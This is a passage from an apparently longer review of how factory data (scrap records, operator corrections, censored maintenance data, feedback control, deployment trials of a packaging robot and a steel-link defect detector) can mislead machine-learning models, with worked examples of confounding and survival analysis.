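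The scrap figures look even less reliable. The recorded quality rate was exactly 100% for 796 of the 884 machines. Subramaniyan suggests that companies may have left a default value in the system instead of measuring quality. A model trained on these figures would learn that machines almost never produce scrap.

Hedman and colleagues also related 90% of the classified stop time to operators' supporting work, but operators did not necessarily cause those stops. The thesis counted the full duration of a mechanical breakdown as influenced by operators, because it depends on how quickly someone responds and repairs the machine.

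Bengtsson, Alm and Tjulin explain that staff easily log breakdowns, but small losses that recur daily and have a quick fix tend to go unrecorded. *Handling of production disturbances in the manufacturing industry*, based on company surveys from 2001 and 2014, reports that managers disagreed about what counts as a disturbance and that companies recorded planned events less fully than downtime. A developer who pools data from several plants may therefore be combining labels that mean different things.

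### When operators correct a problem

Even a complete record can mislead if operators prevent some of the failures. Suppose the temperature leaves its normal range (an "excursion") in 100 batches. Operators correct 80 of the batches and leave the other 20 alone.

| | Batches | Scrapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Left alone | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 16 | 16% |

A model trained only on temperatures and scrap will predict a 16% risk of losing a batch after an excursion. This forecast holds as long as operators keep correcting four excursions out of five. But if the manager decides that 16% is tolerable and tells operators to stop correcting them, the plant could lose 60 of every 100 batches that have an excursion. The plant would then have caused a concept shift by acting on the model, because the same excursion would now carry a different risk.

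The 60% figure depends on the corrected batches being like the uncorrected ones, and they may not have been. Perhaps 16 batches were already ruined when the alarm sounded, and the operators left 12 of them uncorrected because they recognised this. If the other 84 were never at risk, the table would be the same, but the corrections would have saved no batches and the risk without them would be 16%.

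Operators might instead leave the mildest excursions alone, in which case the other 80 batches would have faced a risk above 60%. Without an assumption about how operators chose, the table is consistent with any overall risk from 12%, if none of the corrected batches needed correcting, to 92%, if all of them did. Workload can also make the records misleading, because when several machines fail at once, operators may ignore an excursion and the other failures may spoil the batch anyway.

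Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that something influences both the action and the outcome. *SCOPE* (2025) describes it in business records such as those of bank loans, where the bank chose past interventions according to its existing strategy, not at random.

A developer can reduce confounding by comparing batches that were alike before the operator acted. Let x stand for the recorded details of an excursion, such as its peak temperature and duration. Then

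risk without correction = Σ P(scrap | left alone, x) P(x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of excursion. This works only if x includes everything that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome. It also requires that operators left some excursions of every kind alone. If they always corrected the severe ones, the data cannot show what happens to a severe one without help.

### Rework of LEDs

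Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning*, applied this idea to 69,046 production lots from the manufacturer ams-Osram. A machine makes white LEDs by spraying a layer of phosphor onto a panel of blue LEDs. An operator then decides whether to add another layer, based on the panel's average colour and the number of invalid measurements. Too little phosphor leaves the colour off target, but the operator can't remove any excess.

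Panels that are beyond repair probably get the extra layer more often than panels that already look good. A simple comparison of final yields would therefore make rework look less useful than it is. In the excursion example, correction would look more useful than it was if operators gave up on ruined batches. The direction of the bias depends on the operators' habits, so no standard adjustment can remove it.

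The team used double machine learning, which trains one model to predict the yield and another to predict the operator's decision. It then combines them into a score for each lot:

g(1, x) − g(0, x) + A (Y − g(1, x)) / m(x) − (1 − A) (Y − g(0, x)) / (1 − m(x))

Here g(1, x) and g(0, x) are the predicted yields with and without rework, and m(x) is the predicted probability that an operator would choose rework. Y is the actual yield, and A is 1 for a reworked lot and 0 otherwise.

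Suppose the model predicts that a lot will yield 90% with rework and 87% without, and operators rework a quarter of similar lots. If this lot was reworked and yielded 92%, its score is 3 + 2/0.25 = 11 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point prediction error by 0.25 lets this lot also represent three similar lots that operators did not rework. A single score is noisy, but the average over many lots estimates the effect of rework. To limit overfitting, the method trains the models on some lots and calculates scores for others.

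Schwarz and colleagues restricted their analysis to 47,582 lots for which the right decision was not obvious, because operators had treated similar lots differently. They recommend rework when its estimated benefit exceeds its cost, and report a 2–3% improvement in yield.

The method suits this case well because the data include the only two numbers the operators saw, as well as the workload on the shop floor. An operator could still have noticed something the data do not record, such as a worn spray nozzle, so the team calculated how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to account for the estimated benefit. A trial on the production line, with some borderline decisions made at random, would test the benefit more directly.

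### Parts replaced before they fail

Preventive maintenance hides failures in a similar way. If a plant replaces a bearing after 12 months, the record shows that it lasted at least that long, but not whether it would have failed in month 13 or month 30. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) calls this right censoring, and it is the most common kind of censoring in predictive maintenance.

Survival analysis uses that partial information. Suppose a plant fits 100 new seals and 10 fail in the first year. At the end of the year, it replaces 40 of the working seals during a scheduled overhaul of one production line. Of the 50 still in use, 10 fail in the second year. The Kaplan-Meier method calculates the share surviving each period from the seals still in use at the start of it, then multiplies the shares:

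share surviving two years = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 72%

A developer who used only the 20 failures would conclude that no seal lasts two years. Counting the 40 replaced seals as failures would put survival at 40%. Either mistake would lead the plant to replace seals too early.

Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, use Kaplan-Meier estimates to choose how often to replace a whole group of machines. They prove that their method eventually chooses the cheapest interval, and in their numerical experiments it beat algorithms that estimated the cost of each interval directly. A plant that tries a two-year interval also learns what a one-year interval would have cost, but a plant that always replaces its seals after one year can't learn from its records how many would have survived a second.

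The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the replaced parts were no closer to failure than the ones left in place. This holds when parts are replaced on a schedule, but not when a fitter replaces whichever seals are leaking. If 20 of the 40 replaced seals would have failed in the second year, true two-year survival was 60%, not the estimated 72%. To correct for this, the plant has to record why the fitter replaced each part and preferably what condition it was in.

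Censoring can also remove the most informative part of the sensor data. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates that when damage accelerates as it does in some bearings, the first half of each life contains only about 3% of the information, so a developer would need 32 times as many bearings to compensate. When damage slows down exponentially, the first 60% of a part's life contains 96% of the information. Despite these problems, *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) finds relatively few studies that explicitly apply survival analysis to predictive maintenance.

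### Feedback control

Automatic controllers intervene far more often than people do. Suppose opening a steam valve by one percentage point warms a reactor by 2°C, and a controller opens the valve by one point for every degree the reactor is below its setpoint. A cold feed that would have cooled the reactor by 6°C then cools it by only 2°C, because the controller opens the valve by two points and adds 4°C. With a hot feed, the controller closes the valve instead, and the reactor warms by less than it otherwise would.

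In the archive, an open valve is therefore correlated with a cold reactor. A model that predicts temperature from valve position will learn that opening the valve by one point cools the reactor by 1°C, when doing so actually warms the reactor by 2°C. The model has learned the controller's rule instead of the reactor's response. More data from the same period would reduce the estimate's apparent uncertainty without correcting it.

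Learning how a plant responds while a controller is running is called closed-loop identification. One solution is to add small changes to the valve position that have nothing to do with the feed. With y as the temperature deviation, u as the valve change, d as the disturbance and r as the added change,

y = 2u + d and u = −y + r

If an engineer opens the valve by three points, the controller closes it by two. The valve ends up one point further open and the reactor 2°C warmer, which gives the correct ratio of 2°C per point. Real disturbances are noisy and effects take time, so the engineer has to repeat such tests. An operator's setpoint change can serve the same purpose, but only if the operator was not reacting to the disturbance.

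Good control can also hide a fault. If a heat exchanger gradually clogs, the controller opens the valve further to keep the temperature steady. A detector that receives only the temperature will miss the problem, so the data should also include the valve position. Similarly, the controller of an overloaded robot arm increases the motor current to keep the arm on its path.

### Tests of models that use these records

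Few studies isolate how much yield or intervention records contribute to a model. In virtual metrology, the labels are the measured quality of earlier wafers, so a model can't be trained without them for comparison. The baselines in *SECOM* compare ways of choosing features, all with the same pass or fail labels. It would be more useful to train the model described by Choi and colleagues with and without earlier wafers' results as inputs, keeping everything else the same.

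Research on learning control from operators' logs mostly compares algorithms. *HOFLON* (2025) learns to start up a plant or switch it to another product grade, tasks that plants still largely leave to experienced operators. In a polymerisation reactor and a paper machine, it achieved a higher average reward than the best run in the historical data and beat Implicit Q-Learning, another method that learns from fixed records. This suggests that operators' logs can support good control, but both methods needed logs, so the comparison does not show which parts of the logs mattered.

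A controller that tries to improve on the plant's operators can easily choose an action they rarely took. Suppose operators opened a valve quickly in only three start-ups, and all three happened to go well. A model might rate this action above one with a good record over 200 start-ups. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), a follow-up to *HOFLON*, addresses this by estimating how uncertain each predicted value is.

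*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) argues for historical data over a simulator because realistic chemical processes are hard to simulate. Historical data avoids the gap between simulator and plant, but it contains no examples of actions that operators never tried. Some projects therefore continue training on the plant. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column that learned first from historical operation and then from live data. The survey also notes that process engineers have done little work on using old records to evaluate a new controller before installing it.

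Amazu and colleagues tested whether operators' behaviour predicts how well they handle an alarm. Ninety-two people, mainly chemical engineering students, faced three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The team recorded how quickly participants reacted, which procedures they opened and how they dealt with alarms. Some of these measures helped predict success.

The result is about the operator's response, not the product, and students in a simulator may behave differently from experienced staff. One measure, response time, is known only after the participant's last adjustment in the first emergency, so a model meant to offer timely help could not use it without data leakage.

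A better way to test the value of intervention records is to train the same model with and without operators' corrections added to the process signals, then test both versions on a period when operators followed different rules. If the rules stay the same, a model trained without the corrections can predict scrap well and still give bad advice about whether to correct.

### Arguments for and against using them

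Scrap and correction records show what happened to the actual product, and they include many of the cases that idealised data leave out. haridutt adds that operators improvise and that small maintenance shortcuts accumulate, and that clean data sets rarely capture either.

Confounding is the most serious objection to using records of operator actions, but leaving them out does not remove the confounding. The misleading 16% figure came from ignoring the corrections, and deleting the 80 corrected batches would leave only the 20 that operators chose not to correct. A developer who keeps the records can at least look for differences between the corrected and uncorrected batches and estimate how much they matter.

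Operators also act inconsistently, and a model that imitates them can end up without a clear choice of action, as with the corrections that people gave robots. However, estimating the effect of an action requires some inconsistency. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have improved on the operators' decisions if the operators had all made the same ones.

A model trained to predict operators' decisions can also copy their mistakes. *Causally Learning an Optimal Rework Policy* (Schacht, Klaassen and colleagues, 2023) warns that reworking parts that already meet the specification may damage them. If cautious operators often rework such parts, the model will recommend doing the same, and will score well because it matches their decisions. A model that estimates how rework affects final yield could reveal the mistake, provided that operators sometimes left such parts alone.

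The objection about worker monitoring is different because better statistics cannot answer it. Amazu and colleagues avoided eye trackers and brain-activity caps partly because people may find them intrusive, but a log of each person's reaction times is also surveillance. Operators who expect managers to judge them by their interventions may stop recording those interventions or hesitate to act. Developers usually need to know what an operator saw and did but not who the operator was, so names can be removed. This helps, but in a small plant the time of a shift may be enough to identify someone.

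The table lists the uses that seem defensible despite these objections.

| Record | Defensible use | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap and test results | Label or reward, and input for later batches | A link from each result to its batch |
| Rework and corrections | Input for estimating the effect of the action | A record of what the operator saw, with similar cases treated differently |
| Operators' actions as examples | Imitation where the action improved the outcome | Evidence of the effect, beyond the operator's approval |
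| Replaced parts | Label meaning "lasted at least this long" | The reason for the replacement |
| Valve and setpoint changes | Input | Some changes unrelated to disturbances |
| Alarms | Input | A history of changes to the alarm limits |
| Unclassified stops | None until someone identifies the cause | A review by someone who knows the machine |

The second use is limited because nobody knows, when an excursion begins, whether an operator will correct it. A forecast therefore has to give two risks, one with correction and one without. Training a model to estimate both requires records that keep the trigger, the action and the outcome separate, as *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for robots. Many plants would have to start recording the trigger, because a log entry that reads only "valve opened by hand" does not show what the operator was reacting to.

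## What deployments and practitioners report

The ways a new model will fail often become clear only once it is running on the production line. Earlier scrap counts and operator logs record how the plant ran without the model, so reports from deployment trials can reveal problems that were in neither the simulator nor the archived data.

### A packaging robot at Siemens

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. A two-armed robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a connector cable from a pile of similar bags, then push it into the gap beside the product in a cardboard box. Nothing could stick up, because the box has to close flat.

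The robot ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model related to π0. The team fine-tuned it on demonstrations in which operators steered the real arms using a virtual-reality headset's motion tracking. Any idealisation therefore came from how people arranged the bags and performed the task, not from a simulator's physics.

The team began in a mock cell at a Siemens research laboratory, where it recorded about 900 episodes. A person packing by hand would shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap. Operators could not do either consistently by remote control, and the policy has no memory, which makes repetitive movements like shaking hard to learn. The team therefore switched to a method in which one arm lifts the bag, so that gravity helps the contents settle, and inserts it. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat. With this repeatable method,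 operators recorded faster and made far fewer errors.

The team then had about two weeks with a similar cell on the factory floor. They added light panels, and fixtures that held the box and the bin in place. This kept the workplace constant, which reduced distribution shift. They also simplified the task at first, then removed the simplifications in stages.

| Recordings | Episodes | Conditions |
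|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 693 | Fewer bags, contents settled at one end, every bag safe to grasp where it lay |
| Round 2 | 199 | As in round 1, but the robot might have to move a bag before grasping it |
| Round 3 | 1,401 | No simplifications, so dense piles and scrambled bags |
| Recovery data, collected between rounds | 242 | Failed grasps, several bags picked up at once, poor placement |

The total is 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours. After each round, the team reviewed every episode, removed the erroneous ones (less than 5%) and fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far. The policy had to succeed in at least 70% of test attempts before the next round began.

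### Why the packaging attempts failed

In the final trials, the policy had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one attempt of up to a minute for each bag. Zhu and colleagues classified the failures in the two trials that had no simplifications. Some attempts contained more than one error, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Error | Share of failed attempts | Causes the team observed |
|---|---|---|
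| Bag contents left on top of the product | 65% | Small parts, or parts hidden under the manual; the hook on the cable catching on the manual |
| Several bags grasped | 23% | Edges of transparent bags hard to tell apart |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% | Obstructed view from the wrist camera; a bad grasp earlier in the attempt |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | Gripper not deep enough, at a bad angle or closing on the contents |

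A developer simulating this task would model the bags, the bin and the box, but would probably not think of a cable's hook catching on a sheet of paper. Finding such details is the main benefit of a factory trial.

The team also blames a large proportion of the failures on cameras with a poor view of the objects. More demonstrations from the same cameras would not help much, because a policy cannot respond to a part that the cameras do not show. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding the view from the second arm's camera.

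They write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations" but do not state them. However, two types of error each occurred in 7.7% of failed attempts in the last trial. With no more than 30 attempts, that must mean 1 of 13 failures or 2 of 26. The policy therefore succeeded with at most about 17 of the 30 bags, or 57%, which is below the 70% it needed to pass the earlier rounds.

Each error's share of failures is a rough estimate because the trials were so small. Poor grasps accounted for 23% of failures in one Siemens trial and 7.7% in the other, which may correspond to three failures and one failure, respectively.

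The trial also had no control group. Before the final tests, the team added 1,401 harder episodes, switched from adjusting a small set of added parameters to retraining the whole network, and doubled the number of training steps. The results don't show which of these changes helped, or whether the recovery data did. To test the effect of the recovery data, the team would have had to train the final policy again without the 242 recovery episodes and compare both versions on several hundred bags.

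### Failures staged by an operator

To record recovery data, an operator steered the robot into a failure and then out of it. Zhu and colleagues warn that these staged failures may differ from the ones the policy produces on its own. For example, an operator staging a double grasp might pinch two bags neatly and hold them in view of the camera. When the policy grasps two bags by mistake, the second might hang by one corner, half hidden behind the first. A policy trained only on the neat version may not detect the error.

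Staged failures on a robot have much the same weakness as machined faults in a bearing. Zhu and colleagues would prefer an operator to take over when the policy goes wrong on its own, as in the box-assembly trial with RECAP.

Staging failures is still useful when they are rare or could damage the robot. But this policy failed in 13 of 30 attempts, and at that rate it would have produced 242 failures without staging in about 560 attempts. At one minute each, those attempts would take a little over nine hours, plus the time to reset the scene.

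### Defect detection on forged steel links

In *From Lab to Factory*, Hönel and Nordqvist (2025) tried to detect dents and scratches on forged steel coupling links. Their images were much worse than those in most public inspection benchmarks. Both the links and the background reflected the camera's flash, and the defects were often subtler than the lettering embossed on the metal.

A robot turned each link in front of the camera, which took about 120 images per link. The data set has 3,992 images, 165 of which show a defect. If it includes every image of each link, it covers only about 33 links, so it has the same shortage of distinct objects as the bearing data.

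Hönel and Nordqvist started with CS-Flow, a model that learns which image features are common in sound parts and flags improbable ones. It had averaged an AUROC of 0.987 on an established benchmark. On the links it reached 0.871 with its default settings, but this result looked less promising once they checked which parts of each image it had flagged. They tried several remedies and finally a different model, GLASS.

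| Model and images | AUROC | Regions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CS-Flow, original images | 0.871 | Often the background instead of the defect |
| CS-Flow, background blacked out | 0.802 | In many cases still the background |
| CS-Flow, similar front-facing views only | 0.909 | Often near the defect, sometimes the background |
| CS-Flow, links cut out and centred | 0.867 | Some regions without defects |
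| GLASS, links cut out and centred | 0.941 | Mostly the defect, never the background |

The score of 0.909 is not comparable with the others, because restricting the views also made the test easier.

Blacking out the background lowered the score, so CS-Flow had probably relied on the background for some of its correct answers. The factory collected the damaged links over a long period, and small differences in how people photographed them might have given the model a clue, as the recording day did for the robot arms in FactoryNet, but Hönel and Nordqvist did not test this. They suspect that the model learned a blurred average of the link in all its positions and treated each actual position as a departure from it.

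A test of the effect of rotation used benchmark photographs of cables. A CS-Flow model trained on upright photographs flagged every rotated photograph of an undamaged cable as defective, and its AUROC was 0.63. Adding rotated photographs to the training set raised the AUROC to 0.94. This confirms that CS-Flow handles unfamiliar rotations badly, but rotating a photograph is simpler than turning a solid link, which brings new surfaces into view.

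GLASS learns to find artificial defects, which it makes partly by pasting patches of texture onto images of undamaged parts. Everything in its training images except the defect is real, as with the motor detector that learned from healthy recordings with calculated fault signatures added. The score of 0.941 is encouraging for this kind of partial simulation, but it comes from the best version the team found, so the score on a new set of links would probably be somewhat lower.

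### Estimating errors before installation

Hönel and Nordqvist recommend a procedure for estimating how many errors a detector will make at a given alarm threshold. With their data, a developer would split the 165 defect images in half and add an equal number of defect-free images to each half. The remaining defect-free images, about 3,660, would form the training set.

After training the model, the developer uses one of the mixed sets to choose the threshold and the other to count the errors. Using the same images for both would make the threshold look better than it is. Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the share of defects caught minus the false-alarm rate, but a plant can weigh the cost of a missed defect against that of a false alarm. The developer repeats the process with new random splits, typically at least five to ten times, to see how much the results vary. All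 images of the same link have to stay on the same side of each split to avoid leakage.

This procedure is a sound way to estimate the share of defects caught and the share of defect-free images that cause false alarms. But half the images in each test are defective, so the developer has to use the factory's own defect rate to recalculate the share of alarms that are true. Hönel and Nordqvist report no error rates from the procedure, so it is unknown how well their detector would do on the production line.

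Error rates per image can also be misleading when a plant has to accept or reject whole links. Suppose each image of a sound link has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, and a single alarm is enough to reject the link. With 120 images of each link, the plant would reject about 70% of its good links. Real errors tend to cluster on the same links, so the actual share would be lower, but the plant would still need a rule for combining the images and a test of that rule on whole links.

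### Company accounts and who publishes them

Robot companies often report conditions that surprised them, and Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes three examples. A walking robot from Fauna Robotics coped with almost every surface but tripped on a textured carpet with very high friction. Fetch Robotics simulated a warehouse in which workers always went to the nearest robot, but real workers did not, so its algorithms performed much worse. Some older Agility Robotics robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time.

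Fauna's engineers bought many carpets, and a developer could also widen the range of friction in a simulator. For Fetch's problem, somebody had to watch how people behaved in a warehouse. A robot simulator probably would not include Agility's chip, so varying the simulator's settings could not have prepared the robot for that fault.

Burro, which makes autonomous robots for farms and other outdoor sites, has a longer deployment record. In *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (2026), Vibhor Sood draws on eight years of deployment data to describe conditions that no simulation predicted, such as sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments. For example, crop growth can make a greenhouse look quite different to a robot's cameras in June than it did in March.

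This is a company's testimony about its own product. Sood is Burro's co-founder and head of engineering, according to NVCA's *The Philadelphia Robotics Company Helping American Farms Stay in Business*, and Burro uses its field experience to sell robots. Burro's *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can’t Touch* advertises more than 750 robots, over a million hours of real-world data and more than 200,000 autonomous miles. The last two figures give an average speed of about 0.2 miles per hour, so the hours probably include a lot of time standing still. The figures show that Burro's robots have had many chances to meet unusual conditions, but they don't measure how often the robots failed in them.

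Accounts like these are also selected in ways that make simulation look worse. Conditions that the simulator predicted correctly don't make good stories, so nobody can tell from these accounts how often simulators miss something important. And a company has eight years of data to describe only if its robots worked well enough to stay in use. The Siemens paper is unusual in reporting a disappointing result, which makes it more believable than a success story. Other companies may have run similar trials and published nothing.

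Developers can reasonably use these accounts to choose which conditions to test. For example, one credible report of a robot tripping on carpet is enough reason to test on carpet. But the accounts are poor evidence of how common a failure is or which remedy works best.

### Interviews about data problems

Interviews can cover projects that their developers abandoned and never wrote about. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 53 developers and researchers between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews covered "data cascades", problems with data that compound and cause harm later in a project. Of the participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single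 project.

The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, occurred when a model was used in the physical world. Sambasivan and colleagues link these cascades to training models on clean data and then using them on messy data. For example, eye-disease detection models trained on images without noise failed when small specks of dust appeared on the images. In road-safety projects in India, a camera moving slightly in bad weather could stop a model from detecting traffic violations. Such problems took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the model was in use, and some led developers to abandon the project.

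A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but wildlife patrollers disputed the locations. The team then learned that its data left out most of the poaching attacks. Following the predictions could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places and left other areas exposed.

A few participants deliberately added noisy or altered images to their training data. One said this lowered the quality of the data set but made the model more robust, though the participant gave no measurements. The claim is consistent with the gravitational-wave example, in which a network learned to reject glitches by training on them.

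The percentages do not estimate how common these problems are in industry. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and personal contacts, and relied on participants' memories. The 54.7% figure also covers changes in regulations and human behaviour, so clean training data did not cause every case. Most participants worked in areas such as health, farming and the environment; only one worked in robotics, and the study lists none in manufacturing.

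No comparable survey of people who build models for factories seems to have appeared since, and the closest recent evidence is journalism. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (2026) draws on conversations with dozens of robotics founders, engineers and researchers about the shortage of demonstration data. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a robot needs a fair amount of data before it can do enough useful work to collect good data from deployments. These conversations were mainly about how to get more data, so they do not show whether the problems developers described in 2020 have become less common.
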